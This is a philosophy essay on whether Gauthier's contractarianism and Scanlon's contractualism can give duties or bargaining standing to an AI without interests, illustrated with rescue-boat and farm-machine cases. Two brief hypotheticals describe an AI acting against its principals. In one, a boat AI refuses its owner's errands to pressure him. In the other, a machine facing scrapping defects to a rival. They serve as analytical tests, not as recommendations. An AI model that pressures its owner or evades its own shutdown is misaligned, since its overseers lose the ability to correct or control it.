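# Mutual-advantage contractarianism and artificial agents without interests

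## Two kinds of social contract theory

Mutual-advantage contractarianism is the view that moral duties are terms that self-interested agents would accept because each of them gains. It goes back to Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who published *Leviathan* in 1651, and its most complete modern statement is *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier. Jan Narveson, also a philosopher in Canada, argued for libertarianism from similar premises. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds a related view with a confusingly similar name, contractualism, which says that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting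 principles.

Suppose an AI steers an unmanned rescue boat, and nothing can go better or worse for the AI. A stranger is drowning nearby. The AI can reach him without giving anything up, since it doesn't tire, has no other plans and doesn't mind the risk. On another day, five people are drowning further out, and the only course that would reach them in time would run over and kill a sixth swimmer. Most people would presumably say that the AI should rescue the stranger and should spare the swimmer. What could make either of these a duty for such an AI?

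A contractarian starts with the people who have something to bargain over and asks whether each of them would do better, by their own lights, under a given rule. The rule might send autonomous rescue boats out to strangers, or stop the boats from running swimmers down. Any duties a boat has derive from those people's gains. A contractualist starts with everyone who would have to live with each rule and asks what objection each of them could raise. A drowning stranger has a very strong objection to a rule that lets the boat sit idle, and nobody seems to have much of an objection to a rule that sends it out.

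### Hobbes's state of nature and the bargain

Hobbes asked what life would be like without a government or any rules that people could count on one another to keep. In this "state of nature" people compete for scarce goods, nobody is safe, and life is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". People have reason to leave it because each is vulnerable to the others and each could gain by cooperating with them, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* takes from Narveson. Those who agree mainly out of fear end up with something like libertarianism, with a short list of prohibitions and a sparse government, while those who agree mainly for the sake of what they can produce together also have room for mutual support.

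The agents who strike the bargain have aims of their own, whatever those are, and choose effective means to them. Gauthier adds that their preferences are non-tuistic: they take no interest in the interests of the people they are dealing with. Contractarians can assume this without believing it of real people, because they want to answer a sceptic who asks why anyone should be moral, and an argument that assumed goodwill would not answer him. Donald Hubin objected that real people, who do care about one another, may be unwilling to comply with a bargain that suits people who don't. Susan Dimock, by contrast, warned that if fellow-feeling is allowed into the bargaining, others can exploit the sympathetic, especially women, since most cultures train girls to put other people's well-being ahead of their own.

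The prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-person case in game theory, shows why people need a bargain to secure restraint even when restraint is good for everyone. Two neighboring farmers can each raid the other's crops or leave them alone. The numbers rank the outcomes for each farmer, with the first farmer's number listed first and higher numbers being better.

| | Second farmer holds back | Second farmer raids |
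|---|---|---|
| **First farmer holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First farmer raids** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second farmer holds back, the first gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by raiding. If the second farmer raids, the first gets 0 by holding back and 1 by raiding. The first farmer does better by raiding either way. The same is true of the second, so both raid and each gets 1. Both would prefer the 3 they would each get by holding back together, but a farmer who holds back alone drops from 1 to 0. A self-interested person therefore has reason to accept restraint only as part of an arrangement that also restrains the other person.

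People are still tempted to cheat after they agree, because whoever cheats while the other keeps the agreement gets the payoff of 4. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign to whom people hand over the right to settle their own disputes. Gauthier instead proposed a disposition to act morally towards others who have the same disposition, so that people who have it can trust one another.

### Scanlon's test

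Like contractarians, the people in Scanlon's theory have aims of their own, but they also want, for its own sake, to be able to justify what they do to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* attributes much of the difference between the two theories to this motive. A contractarian may also want to justify himself, but only to get other people to do what serves his interests.

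On Scanlon's test, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed general agreement. The test therefore depends largely on what makes a rejection reasonable. In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen explains this by comparing a rule that permits one person to do something to another with a rule that forbids it. We imagine the lives that individuals would lead if everybody adopted the permissive rule, and then if everybody adopted the strict one. Whatever makes one of those lives less worth choosing is a burden, and a burden is a ground for objecting to the rule. We then compare the strongest objection to each rule. Somebody could reasonably reject the rule that faces the stronger objection, so the other rule stands. Suikkanen's illustration is an act, such as a prank, that mildly amuses the people who do it and hardly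 hurts on any one occasion, but seriously harms people who suffer it repeatedly. Those people have a serious objection to the permissive rule, while the only objection to the strict rule is the loss of a little fun.

Nobody may object to a rule on the ground that it permits wrong acts, because the test has to explain what makes acts wrong. And people may object only on their own behalf, so many people's small complaints cannot be added together to make a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in a television transmitter room, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup final for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would mind, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so the station has to free him.

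Scanlon has since changed his mind about part of this. He still holds that a reason for rejecting a principle must be an individual's own, but he now thinks it was a mistake to weigh that reason against only the strongest reason on the other side. He argues that reasons against rejecting a principle can add up, and uses this to explain why a rescuer who can reach only one of two rocks should go to the one with more people on it.

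The comparison also includes the person who has to act. Scanlon's Rescue Principle requires people to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when they can do it by a slight or even moderate sacrifice, a limit meant to protect the rescuer. Elizabeth Ashford argued that the same reasoning leads much further, perhaps to giving away most of one's income, because even a great sacrifice can be much less bad than an agonising death. Scanlon resists the more extreme versions of this argument because people have to live under a principle for a whole lifetime, and each of them may both need help and have to give it. Everyone has strong reason to want a claim to rescue from a pond, and the sacrifice it requires is small. A patient might also want a general claim on other people's organs in order to gain a few years, but under that principle he would lose the organ again as soon as someone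 turned up who could gain more from it, and meanwhile nobody could count on keeping their own. Scanlon thinks this makes the case for such a claim too weak, though he admits that others may dispute it.

If the boat is the rescuer, there is nothing to weigh on the rescuer's side, because the boat has no income, no body that it wants to keep intact and no projects for a rescue to interrupt. Scanlon's way of resisting Ashford's conclusion also gets weaker, because it relied on the people who might need help being the same people who might have to provide it, and the boat will never need help in the relevant sense. Any limit on the boat's duty to rescue has to come from other people, such as an owner who bought it for another purpose, bathers who don't want it watching them, or someone further along the coast in worse trouble. Contractualists count these people's reasons fully, so the boat's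 duty still has limits, but they don't include the ones that ordinary morality sets to spare the helper.

In cases of harming, by contrast, such as when the boat could reach five people by running over one, the objections that count come from the people in the water, so they remain even if the agent has no burdens of its own. Contractualists also still face a difficulty they already had. Suikkanen illustrates it with Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. The healthy person can object to a rule that permits this, because he would die, and each of the five patients can object to a rule that forbids it for the same reason. Comparing these objections doesn't clearly favour the healthy person, and adding up the patients' objections seems, if anything, to weaken his case. The most promising contractualist reply is probably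 that everyone has reason to want secure control over their own body, which applies equally if the surgeon is a machine.

Scanlon restricts his theory to rational beings, because only they can have reason to accept or reject a moral standard. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he left room for a trustee to reject principles on behalf of a being that cannot reason. Elmore (2021) reports in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* that Scanlon used this device sparingly. He applied it to severely disabled people, on the ground that their parents are human. He allowed it for animals without endorsing it, and preferred to say that causing them pain is open to serious moral objection but does not wrong them. Elmore finds it arbitrary to treat the two cases differently. In 2025, Scanlon still saw no need to strain to include animals.

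A trustee needs something to protect, though. A dog can't argue, but it can suffer, so a trustee can object on its behalf. The AI in the boat may follow an argument perfectly well, but a trustee would have nothing to say for it. Its ability to reason might still give it standing, since contractualists ground moral status in rational agency, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts disrespect as a possible objection over and above any loss of well-being. But Scanlon ties objections to how a principle would affect the objector's life, and nothing affects the boat's AI for better or worse. On his account, it seems able to understand justifications but has no complaints for them to answer.

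### Where the theories part

| | Contractarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|
| **Motive of the parties** | To advance their own aims | To be able to justify their conduct to others, while pursuing aims of their own |
| **Starting point** | What each would have without an agreement | The equal moral status of persons who can weigh reasons |
| **Whom it covers** | Those who can contribute to the gains from cooperation, or threaten to upset them | All who can weigh reasons, and perhaps others through a trustee |
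| **Why the result binds** | Each does better with the rules than without them | The rules make possible a relation of mutual recognition that people have good reason to want |

Most of the disagreement stems from the starting point. Contractarians try to derive moral reasons from non-moral ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* explains that if they succeed, the question "why be moral?" becomes the less troubling "why be rational?", and the resulting rules should hold up even among knaves. Critics answer that most people are not knaves. Self-interested bargainers who cannot trust each other may settle for second-best rules that more trusting people would find silly and inefficient.

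Scanlon makes a different complaint, that on the accounts he opposes, other people's reasons affect what a person must accept only if that person happens to care about them or has to reckon with what they will do. He makes the point against the philosopher Gerald Gaus and extends it to Gauthier. He asks what respect this shows for people whose need is dismissed by others who think them unworthy of help. A contractarian can reply that Scanlon has simply built morality into his starting assumptions. Scanlon partly concedes this. He can find no more basic justification for his claims about what people have reason to want, and although he calls such claims bedrock, he wonders whether they are sand.

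Neither theory requires an actual agreement, so David Hume's eighteenth-century point that our ancestors' consent does not bind us does not count against them. In the twentieth century, Ronald Dworkin added that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. Gauthier's defenders answer that the contract is a thought experiment for finding out what rationality requires. *Utilitarianism and Contractualism* also rejects the idea of a tacit deal already in force ("I won't hit you if you don't hit me"), because it implausibly reduces moral motivation to self-interest. Contractarians can accept that charge, since they set out to find a morality that self-interested people have reason to keep.

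Neither account of why the rules bind applies to the boat as it stands. The boat cannot do better under the rules than without them, and if it wants nothing, it doesn't want to justify itself either.

### Constraints, duties of aid and places in the bargain

The boat's two situations involve different kinds of duty. A constraint is a duty not to treat someone in a certain way, even to bring about more good. The boat is under a constraint if it must not run the swimmer down even to save five others. A duty of aid is a duty to help someone whose need one did not cause, such as the stranger. Self-interested people have an obvious motive to accept constraints if others accept them too, as the two farmers do, but it is less obvious what they would gain by promising to help strangers.

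An agent can occupy one of three places in such a bargain. A party is an agent who must agree to the bargain and must gain from it. Both farmers are parties, because neither has a reason to sign if the bargain leaves him with less than 1. A protected non-party has no say in the terms, but some party has insisted on its protection as part of the deal. For example, the first farmer might refuse any deal unless the second also leaves his dog alone. The dog is then safe because the farmer insisted, so its standing derives from his.

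An instrument is a thing or agent whose conduct the bargain regulates but which has no share in the gains and no say in the terms. Suppose the first farmer acquires a machine that can strip a field overnight. The second farmer now wants a rule about the machine as well as a rule about his neighbour, and he will hold out for one. But a matrix for the second farmer and the machine would contain only the farmer's payoffs, because the machine has no interests. He would much prefer that it hold back, but he has nothing to offer it in return, and he doesn't need to offer it anything if its owner can set it to stay out of his field. The owner may also insist that nobody smash the machine, which would make it both an instrument and a protected non-party.

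By stipulation, the AI in the boat perceives, plans, understands rules and arguments, and acts on them with skill, possibly with more skill than any person. It also has no interests in either of the two senses philosophers usually have in mind. It has no preferences of its own that events could satisfy or frustrate, and it has no welfare, so no pleasure, pain or anything else that would make its existence go well or badly. A system might have one kind of interest without the other, for example by pursuing goals of its own while feeling nothing, but that would be a different case. Neither theory of the contract determines whether any real system fits the stipulation.

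## What an agent needs in order to be a party

The two farmers can strike a bargain because each meets four conditions. He can end up better or worse off, he can give or withhold something the other wants, he can understand and accept a proposed rule, and he can keep to it afterwards. Most adults meet all four, so it rarely matters which of them a bargain depends on, but in other cases an agent meets only some of them.

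| | Can gain | Can give or withhold | Can understand and accept | Can keep terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A farmer** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A horse** | Yes | Yes, it can pull or balk | No | No |
| **A person who depends on others for everything** | Yes | Little or nothing | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| **An AI without interests** | No | Yes | It can understand; whether it can accept is disputable | Yes, if someone builds it to |

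According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians have reason to include only those who can both benefit and return benefits to others. They therefore have no reason to include a dependent person who can benefit but has nothing to return, or an AI without interests, which can do a great deal for other people but cannot benefit from anything they do.

### Hume's weak creatures and a strong machine

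In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume asks when people need rules of justice by changing one feature of human life at a time and checking whether rules of property would still be useful. If nature supplied everything in such abundance that nobody could want more, nobody would call a thing his own, just as nobody now claims the air. If people cared as much for everyone else as for themselves, they would have no use for promises or fences. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever keeps them afloat, regardless of who owns it. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but work can produce more of them, and people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fair dealing. John Rawls later called such conditions the circumstances of justice.

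Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak, in body and mind, that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and that they could own nothing because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. These creatures have plenty to lose and can understand what is happening to them, so they fail only the second condition. Hume can rely on our humanity to protect them, but a contractarian who starts from people with no concern for one another can't.

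Hume's own examples give reason for some caution in deciding who is that weak. He compares the creatures to animals, but adds that Europeans' superiority over the people he calls "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same position toward those people, and to abandon humanity along with justice. He also says that in many nations men together have enough force to keep women without property, though he thinks women can usually break up the men's alliance. Whether someone can make trouble therefore depends partly on who sides with whom, and the stronger side is usually the one that judges who is too weak to make any.

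The first farmer's harvesting machine has the opposite problem. It can add to what the farmers produce together or wreck it, and either is enough to meet the second condition. But however strong it is, it has no resentment to make anyone feel. It is also permanently in Hume's age of abundance because it wants nothing, whereas people would need more of everything to get there. The farmers still need rules about what the machine does to their fields, since their own goods are still scarce, but they don't need any rules for its benefit.

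A tractor also contributes to the harvest, but it is clearly not a party to the negotiations. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, a lecture he gave while finishing *Morals by Agreement*, draws a distinction that helps explain why an AI is a less obvious case. In his example, Jane wants to go to a party, but only if Brian stays away. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, then Jane can treat his attendance as a fixed circumstance, like the weather, and only has to estimate the odds. Gauthier calls this parametric choice. But if Brian is also deciding, and wants to go only if Jane does, then each has to predict the other's choice, which depends on the other's prediction of their own. This is strategic choice, and he thinks that moral principles belong here.

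For the second farmer, a tractor is just part of his circumstances, as the weather is. A capable AI can anticipate what he will do, including how he will act because he anticipates the AI, so in that sense he faces a strategic problem. But if the AI has no preferences, its moves serve whatever goal its owner set, and the second farmer is really playing against the owner, who is using the AI as a tool.

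### Why Hobbes made no covenants with beasts

Hobbes excludes animals because they cannot accept terms. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, the fourteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he defines a contract as a mutual transfer of rights. A contract is a covenant when one party has yet to perform his part and the other trusts him to do it. Animals don't understand speech, so they can neither accept a right nor transfer one. Hobbes thinks covenants with God are impossible too, unless God reveals himself or speaks through a deputy, because otherwise we would not know whether he had accepted. So a party must be able to accept terms, and others must be able to tell that it has.

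An AI that understands rules and arguments isn't in the position of the beasts, and it could go through the terms more carefully than either farmer. But Hobbes also holds that whoever gives up a right does so for some good to himself, and an AI can't meet that requirement so easily. If a man's words seem to give up the right to resist people trying to kill him, Hobbes denies that he meant them that way. The man can't have been aiming at any good to himself, so he must have misunderstood how others would interpret what he said.

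An AI without interests would be in that man's position with every promise it made. Nothing is a good to it, so if Hobbes's reasoning applies to machines at all, nothing it said could count as giving up a right. It couldn't even make a gift, Hobbes's term for a one-sided transfer, because his givers also want something for themselves, such as friendship, a reputation for charity, relief from the pain of compassion or a reward in heaven.

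A contractarian can drop this part of Hobbes's psychology and say that an agent accepts a rule if it signals agreement and then acts accordingly, which the machine can do. The signal would be useful to the second farmer because he could learn from it what the machine is going to do, but he could learn the same from its owner or its settings. When a person accepts a rule, we usually also learn that he would rather have the rule than not, and we don't learn this when the machine accepts one.

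Keeping the terms raises a similar problem. Hobbes thought that words are too weak to hold people to their covenants unless they fear the consequences of breaking them or, more rarely, take pride in not needing to break them. An AI without interests has no reason to fear those consequences. Gauthier relied instead on a disposition to cooperate with others who share it. He argued that a self-interested person would choose to acquire this disposition because other cooperators would then offer her opportunities that they deny to an egoist. The AI has no such reason to choose it, but an engineer could still install it, and the neighbours may care only that it works. If the condition is only reliability, a well-built machine might meet it better than most farmers.

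The machine's inability to gain matters because, in Hobbes and Gauthier, the prospect of gain is also what leads people to accept terms and keep them. Suppose the farmers include the machine in the bargaining anyway. No rule is worse for it than any other, so it has no reason to reject one, and nobody has to improve an offer to keep it from leaving. If it did refuse, the farmers would treat the refusal as a malfunction and have the machine repaired.

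### Four ways to have no interests

People who say that a machine has no interests may mean that it isn't conscious, has no welfare, has no preferences, or prefers only that other people's wishes be met. The AI in the rescue boat has neither welfare nor preferences. A contractarian like Gauthier would treat some of the other cases very differently.

An agent does not need to be conscious to be a party. Gauthier starts from the egoist who pursues his own greatest happiness, but generalises to anyone who maximises whatever he values, "perhaps his own happiness, perhaps not". When nobody else is adapting to his choice, a rational agent behaves as if he were maximising the expected value of some function over the possible outcomes. Gauthier requires only that the function measure the distances between outcomes as well as their order, as a thermometer does for temperatures. The zero and the size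 of a degree are arbitrary, but every degree is the same size. An agent's attitude to gambles can supply such a measure. If a farmer is indifferent between a middling harvest for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, then he values the middling harvest halfway between the other two.

None of this requires the agent to feel anything. Hubin (1991) points out in *Non-tuism* that people can have considered desires about anything, and that their utility, in Gauthier's sense, depends on how far those desires are satisfied. So people who live long after us can raise or lower our utility, although we will never know about it. A woman who wants a forest to be standing in three hundred years has lower utility if someone fells it in two hundred. Gauthier sometimes wrote as if only people whose lives overlap could benefit or harm one another. Hubin suspects that Gauthier confused a person's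 interests, meaning her preferences, with her interest, meaning her well-being.

The same distinction applies to welfare. Hubin thinks any plausible account of well-being includes more than the satisfaction of desires, but he notes that Gauthier offers no account of well-being apart from utility. A machine might have stable preferences about how the sea bed is mapped but no welfare that the mapping could improve. It would still gain in the sense relevant to the bargain. A newborn baby's life, by contrast, can already go well or badly, but she has no considered preferences that a bargainer could argue for.

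If an agent has no preferences, there is nothing to measure. Gauthier treats the value of an outcome as a set of values, one for each person it affects, and the boat's AI adds nothing to the set. The boat does behave as if it valued rescues, since it reliably heads for people in trouble, but a thermostat also behaves as if it valued a room at twenty degrees. Behaviour that fits a goal should not be enough to make something a party, because a thermostat would then count as one.

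A more useful test for bargaining is whether the agent would refuse to cooperate until its terms were met. If an AI-controlled boat refused its owner's other errands until he let it go on rescuing people, and went back to work once he agreed, he would have to treat rescue as something it wanted. If it rescues people under one setting, ignores them under another, and never resists the change, the ranking of outcomes belongs to whoever controls the setting. Whether any present AI system has preferences stable enough to bargain for is an empirical question.

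A non-conscious machine that met these requirements could therefore be a party, which seems wrong to many people. One critic of Gauthier imagines a system with no consciousness that people would benefit from cooperating with. It strongly prefers that nobody take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert, even if it will never find out. On Gauthier's view, a traveller has the same kind of reason to leave the gummy bears at home as to refrain from beating up a homeless man for fun, because either act would break terms that it was in his interest to have. Presumably he should also feel the same kind of guilt for either act. The critic objects that the theory bases protection on the ability to bargain, when what seems to matter about the homeless man is that he can suffer.

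I think this objection is worth pressing hard against contractarianism as a complete account of morality. Gauthier can't answer it by adding consciousness as a fifth condition, because his bargainers would have no reason to accept the addition. They need the cooperation of anyone who can help or hurt them, whether or not that agent feels anything. Gauthier can reply that he set out to give a reason for restraint to people who don't care whether anyone suffers, and that those who do care remain free to act on it. Even the critic has some sympathy with part of this reply, since he thinks that an agent that could have cheated and didn't is a friend of a sort, whatever the truth about its inner life.

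### Leaving fellow-feeling out of the bargain

An agent that prefers only that other people's wishes be met is a harder case, because contractarians disagree about whether such preferences count. Gauthier's non-tuism excludes concern for one's partners, but in his 1983 lecture he allows even an egoist to have interests directed at other people, as long as they don't simply depend on those people's own interests. For example, a woman might want her brother to stop drinking, whatever he thinks about it. Wanting him to have whatever he wants would not qualify, because that interest depends entirely on his.

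Gauthier had reasons for the restriction besides answering the sceptic. He worried that sociable people might end up in arrangements that exploit them. He also thought that counting sympathy would count some people twice, since if Carol wants Ben to do well, Ben's gains count once for him and again through her. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, looks for a rationale in what he calls a fundamental evaluation of morality. Someone who wants to know whether the rules of justice are worth having shouldn't rely on feelings those rules may have produced.

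If Hubin is right about compliance, the restriction defeats Gauthier's main purpose. Suppose the two farmers are sisters, and each would rather go a little short than see the other hungry. Two strangers with the same land might agree that each keeps what she grows, but the sisters would both prefer that whoever has the better harvest shares it. If someone tells them to follow the strangers' rule because they would have agreed to it had they not loved each other, they can fairly ask why that gives them a reason to follow it. Gauthier had made much the same complaint about theories in which people choose principles under special circumstances, which he said fail to show that it is rational to comply in actual circumstances.

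Gauthier partly conceded when critics raised these problems, but he called his change provisional and said he would be pleased if a less radical one was enough. Hubin replied that Gauthier needed a more radical change and should be glad to drop non-tuism altogether.

In *Defending Non-Tuism*, Dimock (1999) tried to rescue non-tuism by recommending that people leave sympathy out of the bargaining, not that they get rid of it. A case that Hubin takes from the logician Raymond Smullyan illustrates her worry. Two boys are dividing a cake. One cares only about how much he gets, and the other cares only about how equal the shares are. The first asks for all of it and the second proposes half each. If they meet halfway, the first boy gets three quarters. The second boy gets only half of his fair share because of his concern for fairness, and he would have got more by opening with a less reasonable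 proposal.

Dimock can't simply call this unfair, because for a contractarian the bargain has to come before any standard of fairness. She has to show that people do better, by their own standards, if they keep such concerns out of the negotiations. Morris doubted that this argument could work for anyone who holds, as Gauthier does, that value depends on whatever people prefer. If the second boy really prefers equality to cake, it is hard to see how his preference has harmed him. Dimock gives up the complaint about double counting. Following her commentator Bob Bright, she argues that if Ben gains from Carol's affection, a rational bargain has to give the third party a matching gain, so everyone is counted twice.

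Hubin seems to be right about compliance, since a rule that suits nobody's actual preferences gives nobody a reason to follow it. But Dimock has identified a real disadvantage of letting sympathy influence bargaining, and many sympathetic people would probably agree to set it aside if the others did too. They could still be generous afterwards with what they had secured, though this assumes that they have something to secure.

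### An AI that wants only to help

Morris describes degrees of altruism with a simple formula. Let P₁ stand for how well Annabel does, leaving aside her concern for anyone else, and P₂ for how well a second person does. Annabel then maximises

U = wP₁ + yP₂

where w and y are the weights she gives to each. If y is zero she is a pure egoist, and if w is zero she is a pure altruist.

Suppose that Annabel is a pure altruist and the parties follow Dimock's advice to leave out yP₂, the part of her preferences that concerns her partner. Annabel still has a body, limited time and a need to eat, so P₁, the part that concerns herself, remains. A bargainer can claim a share on her behalf even though she wouldn't have asked for one, so the restriction protects her from her own generosity. If a perfectly helpful AI took her place, nothing would remain without yP₂, because the AI has nothing of its own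 for w to multiply, and the same restriction would exclude it from the bargain.

If the parties follow Hubin instead and count the whole of U, the AI does gain whenever its partner gains. It still has nothing to bargain over, because it prefers every outcome that its partner prefers. Hume makes a similar point about an imaginary society of universal friendship, asking why he should bind a friend by a promise to do him a service when the friend already wants above all to make him happy. His one exception is a service that would hurt the friend more than it helped Hume, in which case Hume would be the first to stop the friend. This exception doesn't apply to an AI that has no welfare, because no service could hurt it.

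So on either view the helpful AI has nothing of its own to bargain for. It might still bargain for someone else. Gauthier's restriction covers only preferences about the people one is dealing with, so an AI devoted to the first farmer could bargain with the second as hard as the first farmer would himself. But it would then be representing the first farmer, as a lawyer would, and if he is also taking part, it adds no claim beyond his.

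The result is less secure when the AI wants to help many people whose wishes conflict, because it then needs some way of weighing those wishes against one another. Suppose the rescue boat's AI counts everybody's wishes equally, while the owner would like his own to count ten times as much. They rank some outcomes differently, so the AI has something to bargain for. Dimock would not classify all such preferences as tuistic. She excludes general preferences about how satisfaction is spread across a society, because they concern people with whom one is not, and could not be, interacting. An AI that wants people to be healthy whether they like it or not also has an aim of its own, for the same reason as the woman with the drinking brother. Knowing that an AI only wants to help therefore settles the matter only if the AI also defers to someone about whom to help and how.

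### Goals that a designer supplied

Suppose an engineer builds a machine to map the sea bed, and it develops a stable preference for mapping. It would trade favours to be allowed to continue. One might object that the preference is really the engineer's, and that the machine is bargaining to advance his goal.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier describes a being whose motivations stand outside social life, and remarks that his concern is with her values, "not with her origins". That view is natural for someone who takes preferences as given. People get their first preferences from parents, neighbours and natural selection, not by choice. We usually still count a man's love of the sea as his own if he got it from his father.

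Morris is less willing to ignore where preferences come from. He thinks that for a fundamental evaluation we may have to set aside preferences that came about in certain ways. He mentions an old dispute in economics about whether free purchases show that an economy serves consumers well. Critics were not persuaded, because they thought producers had created much of the demand. If an institution creates the wishes it satisfies, the fact that it satisfies them is poor evidence in its favour. The same objection applies to an engineer who builds machines that love their work and then cites their contentment to justify the arrangement.

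The other parties have a more practical reason to care. Suppose the first farmer builds ten machines, each of which wants his barn to be full, and demands a share of the gains for every one of them. The second farmer would be foolish to agree, because his neighbour could then claim a larger share by building an eleventh. He can refuse without settling whose goals they are. The first farmer can switch the machines off or give them new goals, so a deal with him covers all of them.

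His position changes if the first farmer loses that control. Suppose the engineer decides to scrap the mapping machine, and it offers its services to a rival in exchange for fuel and a berth. Its goal came from the engineer, but he no longer shares it and can't take it back. Anyone who wants the machine's cooperation now has to offer it something, because an agreement with the engineer won't secure that cooperation. For the purposes of the bargain, a goal seems to be the agent's own when others have to deal with the agent itself to change what it does. A designer can supply such a goal if he can't withdraw it at will.

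## How the gains are divided, and why an agent without interests drops out

The farmers in the prisoner's dilemma have only one sensible way to cooperate, which is to both hold back. Gauthier points out that most cases are harder, because many arrangements would leave everyone better off than no agreement, and each person wants the terms that favour them. A contractarian therefore needs a rule for choosing among these arrangements. The usual rules compare how much each party stands to gain, so they don't work if one party can't gain anything.

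Suppose the two farmers, A and B, are considering a joint project. Working alone, A has 2 units of grain and B has 4. The project needs A, B and a machine, M, and would yield 12 more units, net of M's fuel and repairs. Each extra unit is worth as much to its owner as the one before, so grain can stand in for utility. At first, M is treated as equipment, and only A and B bargain.

### Minimax relative concession

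Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, sets out the procedure of *Morals by Agreement*. The parties first fix the initial position, which is what each has if they reach no agreement. Gauthier doesn't accept whatever people already hold, because they may have got it by force or fraud. He uses a separate rule, the Lockean proviso, to decide which holdings count. Assume that A's 2 units and B's 4 pass that test.

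Each party then claims the most it could get from the project. No party may claim part of a surplus it didn't help create, and none should claim so much that the others would do better to leave. A can claim all 12 new units on top of its original 2, which makes 14 and leaves B no worse off than before. B can likewise claim 16. They can't both have the whole surplus, so at least one has to give something up.

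Gauthier measures what a party gives up as a share of what it could have gained:

relative concession = (greatest claim − offer) / (greatest claim − initial position)

A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets everything it claimed and 1 if it gets nothing beyond its initial position. Here are some ways of dividing the 12 units.

| Gains of A and B | A's relative concession | B's relative concession | Larger of the two |
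|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 9/12 | 3/12 | 9/12 |
| 4 and 8 | 8/12 | 4/12 | 8/12 |
| 6 and 6 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 |
| 8 and 4 | 4/12 | 8/12 | 8/12 |

The principle of minimax relative concession selects the outcome whose largest relative concession is smallest. A and B therefore gain 6 each and end up with 8 and 10.

Gauthier's argument for the principle assumes that the parties are equally rational. Each wants the best terms available and knows that the other does too, so neither can expect the other to accept terms that they would refuse in the other's place. If B holds out for 8 of the 12 units, B is asking A to give up two thirds of A's possible gain while giving up only one third of B's own. Gauthier borrows a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen that the party making the smaller relative concession must concede next, so B gives way until both have given up the same proportion of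 their possible gain.

This rule doesn't require comparing A's utility with B's, because each concession is a fraction of that party's own possible gain. If A counted grain in half-units, all of A's numbers would double, but the fraction would stay the same.

### The 2013 revision and the Nash product

In 2013 Gauthier restated the rule in terms of gains. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a party's potential gain is the difference between its payoff if it received all the benefits of cooperation and its payoff if it received none. Its proportionate gain is its actual gain divided by its potential gain. The principle of maximin proportionate gain selects the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible.

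If A gains 6 out of a possible 12, A's proportionate gain and relative concession are both a half. The two always add up to 1, so minimising the largest relative concession is the same as maximising the smallest proportionate gain. The philosopher Michael Moehler therefore treats them as one principle with two names (Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Rational Choice Theory* summarises his article).

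Gauthier changed his argument for the principle. He no longer presented the choice of moral rules as a bargaining problem for people who each maximise their own utility. The parties now aim at a Pareto-optimal outcome, where nobody could gain more without someone else getting less. *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that he came to think the orthodox theory of rational choice was mistaken and wanted to replace it with one based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation. Moehler agrees with him that the orthodox theory can't justify maximin proportionate gain. But Pareto-optimality can't select a division by itself either. If A and B divide a gain of 12, giving A 3 and B 9 is just as Pareto-optimal as giving each 6, because in both cases neither could get more without the other getting less.

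The best-known alternative comes from the mathematician John Nash, who multiplied the parties' gains and chose the outcome with the largest product. If A and B gain 6 each, the product is 36. It falls to 32 if they gain 4 and 8, and to 27 if they gain 3 and 9. So Nash's rule selects the same outcome as Gauthier's in this case.

The two rules divide the gains differently if A's barn has room for only 6 more units and any grain left outside rots. A can now claim a gain of only 6, while B can still claim 12. Under Gauthier's rule A gains 4 and B gains 8, because each gives up a third of what they could have had. Under Nash's rule they still gain 6 each. Nash assumed that the result should stay the same if we remove options the parties weren't going to choose anyway, an axiom called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gauthier's rule violates it, because the most that A could have gained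 affects how much A counts as conceding.

Nash's and Gauthier's formulas can divide the gains very differently. In a case from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, can hear each other through the wall, and Matthew minds the noise less. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Matthew would play 93 per cent of the time under Nash's formula and 56 per cent under Gauthier's.

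### Giving the machine a seat

Now suppose that A and B treat M as a third party because they can't do the project without it. M has no preferences and no welfare, so no outcome is better for it than any other, and its greatest claim is the same as its initial position. Its relative concession and its proportionate gain are therefore both 0/0, which is undefined.

We could assign M a relative concession by convention. If we set it at 0, because M gives up nothing, the largest concession is always A's or B's, and the rule works as if M weren't there. If we set it at 1, because M gains nothing, the largest concession is 1 whatever A and B receive, so every division ties. Nothing about M makes either convention more accurate, and the first is more useful only because it takes M out of the calculation.

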